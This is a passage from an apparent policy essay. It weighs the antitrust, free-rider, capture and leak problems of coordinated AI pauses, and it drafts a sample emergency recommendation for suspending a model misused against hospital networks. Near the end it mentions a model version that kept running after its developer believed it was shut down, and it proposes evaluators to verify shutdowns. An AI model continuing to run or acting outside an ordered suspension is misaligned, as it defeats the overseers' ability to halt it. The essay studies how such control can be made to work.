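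The subscribers' lawsuit shows how quickly the problem can arise. The subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, mainly because the heads of the other companies had publicly agreed with him (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a pact to restrict output, but the case was still going in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That month, four non-profit groups asked a Californian court for the opposite, an order to stop five companies from developing new models (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*).

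AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), but officials seem unwilling to grant it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspected the companies of "moat-digging", and a senior Justice Department official, who thought existing law was flexible enough. Guidance from 2014 already lets companies share technical details of cyber threats. By the same reasoning, developers could probably tell each other about a fault in a model, but not agree on when to release its successor.

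A private pact is therefore the most legally exposed of the four designs. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, though Felstead warns that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Advice to states is the safest design if it leads to a legal order, because companies that obey the order are not conspiring.

Direct advice falls somewhere in between. A company that reads a public recommendation and decides for itself whether to follow it has not entered into an agreement. But in *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, addressed to all eight by name, asking them to impose conditions on rival cinemas. When the distributors complied, the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer that they had agreed with one another. If an international body sent every developer one letter asking them to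 stop training, and they did, a court could draw the same inference. A request that one developer restrict one model would not create that risk.

Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act could also protect a joint pause. It gives firms a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. The emergency agency FEMA used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during COVID-19. The government must first find a threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. A president who opposes slowing down is unlikely to start that process, and the law would not protect the companies from European competition law.

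Time is also a problem. In 2020 the American authorities promised to review COVID-19 collaborations within seven days, which was fast for them. A 72-hour recommendation could expire before a review like that ended, so lawyers would have to clear the template beforehand.

### Rivals who stay out

A developer that pauses alone may simply lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position this way. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. The request gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

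This objection is strong against a general pause but weak against a narrow suspension, because a fault in one developer's model doesn't require its competitors to do anything. If a hypothetical developer earned $100 million a day, a quarter of it from customers who need the suspended tools, switching those tools off for three days would cost it about $75 million, plus whatever it lost when customers moved elsewhere. That would be unpleasant, but it would cost far less than losing six months.

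For a general pause, the designs differ in how they treat a firm that refuses. Amodei concedes that regulation works best because it covers companies unwilling to cooperate. A private pact or a contract lets them refuse, as Meta did with the European code. Advice to every firm at least puts the refusal on record. None of this helps unless China takes part, and *China Daily* has already mocked Amodei's plan as a "club" whose rules were written before anyone knew who the members would be.

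### Capture and leaks

Companies that help design the rules may design them to hurt their competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would suit Anthropic, which can afford it, and stifle newcomers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes much the same charge. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the charge but doesn't address the suspicion that a large company could use the rules against another large company.

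The same worry applies to the evaluators. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. A contract of that size gives an evaluator a reason to keep its client happy.

Addressing recommendations only to states does not prevent capture, because firms can lobby governments or influence the international body's experts. The World Internet Conference report has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax, firms that might one day receive such recommendations. Their knowledge was presumably useful, so a sensible rule would let such people give evidence but not vote, and would require their interests to be published. Opening contracts to inspection could also guard against capture. A private pact is the hardest to protect, since the firms that make a decision also gain or lose from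 it.

Recommendations may need to be kept secret, because a warning about a flaw in a particular model would alert anyone who wants to exploit it. The warning could also move share prices, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November.

Sending a confidential warning to firms would add little to the risk of a leak if every state already received it. Suppose each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With 196 states, as under the IHR, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁶, or about 86 percent. Adding 20 firms raises it to 89 percent. If the body instead told only the 20 firms and the 5 governments with authority over them, the chance would be about 22 percent. The 1 percent is illustrative, but with any similar figure, the number of states told affects the risk much more than whether firms are told.

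The body issuing an emergency recommendation should publish what it wants people to do and share the technical explanation only with those who need it. A contract could add penalties for leaking. With a coordinated pause among firms, the difficulty is instead that each developer has to tell its competitors that its model has failed a test.

### A sample recommendation

These objections are weakest against recommendations addressed to states and firms together, provided that governments already have their powers in place and the large developers and hosts have already agreed to the terms. Firms can then act at once, and a government can compel those that don't.

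Suppose the body declares an emergency at noon UTC on a Monday because someone is using model X to break into hospital networks. The model's parameters are private, and its American developer has customers in the EU. The recommendation might read as follows. The last column assumes a treaty like the IHR and no advance contracts.

| Addressee | Text | Legal force or consent |
|---|---|---|
| States | Make sure that the developer and hosts of model X under your authority suspend its use of external tools until noon UTC on Thursday, except for the hospitals and network defenders in the annex. By noon on Tuesday, tell us what you have done or why you have not acted. | The request to act is advice. The duty to report binds states if the treaty contains one. |
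| Developer of model X | Switch off external tools in every version, including those your own staff use, with the same exceptions. Keep all logs. Confirm by midnight on Monday. | Consent, unless a government issues an order. A US Commerce letter could cover foreign users, though its legality is doubtful. The European Commission could act for the EU market. |
| Other developers | Test your models for the fault in the annex and report the result to your own government. Decide for yourselves what to do about them. | Consent, apart from any national reporting law |
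| Cloud providers | If you host model X, switch off its tools on your service. If you rent computers to its developer, preserve your records and leave the account open. | Consent, or the provider's own contract with the developer |
| Chipmakers | Continue shipments. Name someone who can identify the buyers of particular chips if your government asks. | Consent |

Under the treaty itself, only the states' duty to report would be binding. Every measure that might protect the hospitals would depend on the firms' consent until a government intervened. Contracts signed in advance would make the recommendations to model X's developer and hosts binding, but no arbitrator could hear a dispute before Thursday, so compliance would depend on the threat of damages afterwards.

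The line for other developers contains no request to restrict anything, because of competition law. The line for chipmakers contains almost no requests, because stopping shipments would not help within three days. It is still worth including, since a chipmaker that heard of an emergency and received no advice might halt deliveries as a precaution, much as Korean Air stopped flying to Nairobi.

Someone would also have to check the developer's confirmation. In July, OpenAI believed it had shut down a family of models, but one version was still running. Embedded evaluators could look for versions still running on Monday night, if the company gave them enough access. By Wednesday the body would have to say whether it would extend the suspension, so that hospitals and other customers had a day to prepare.
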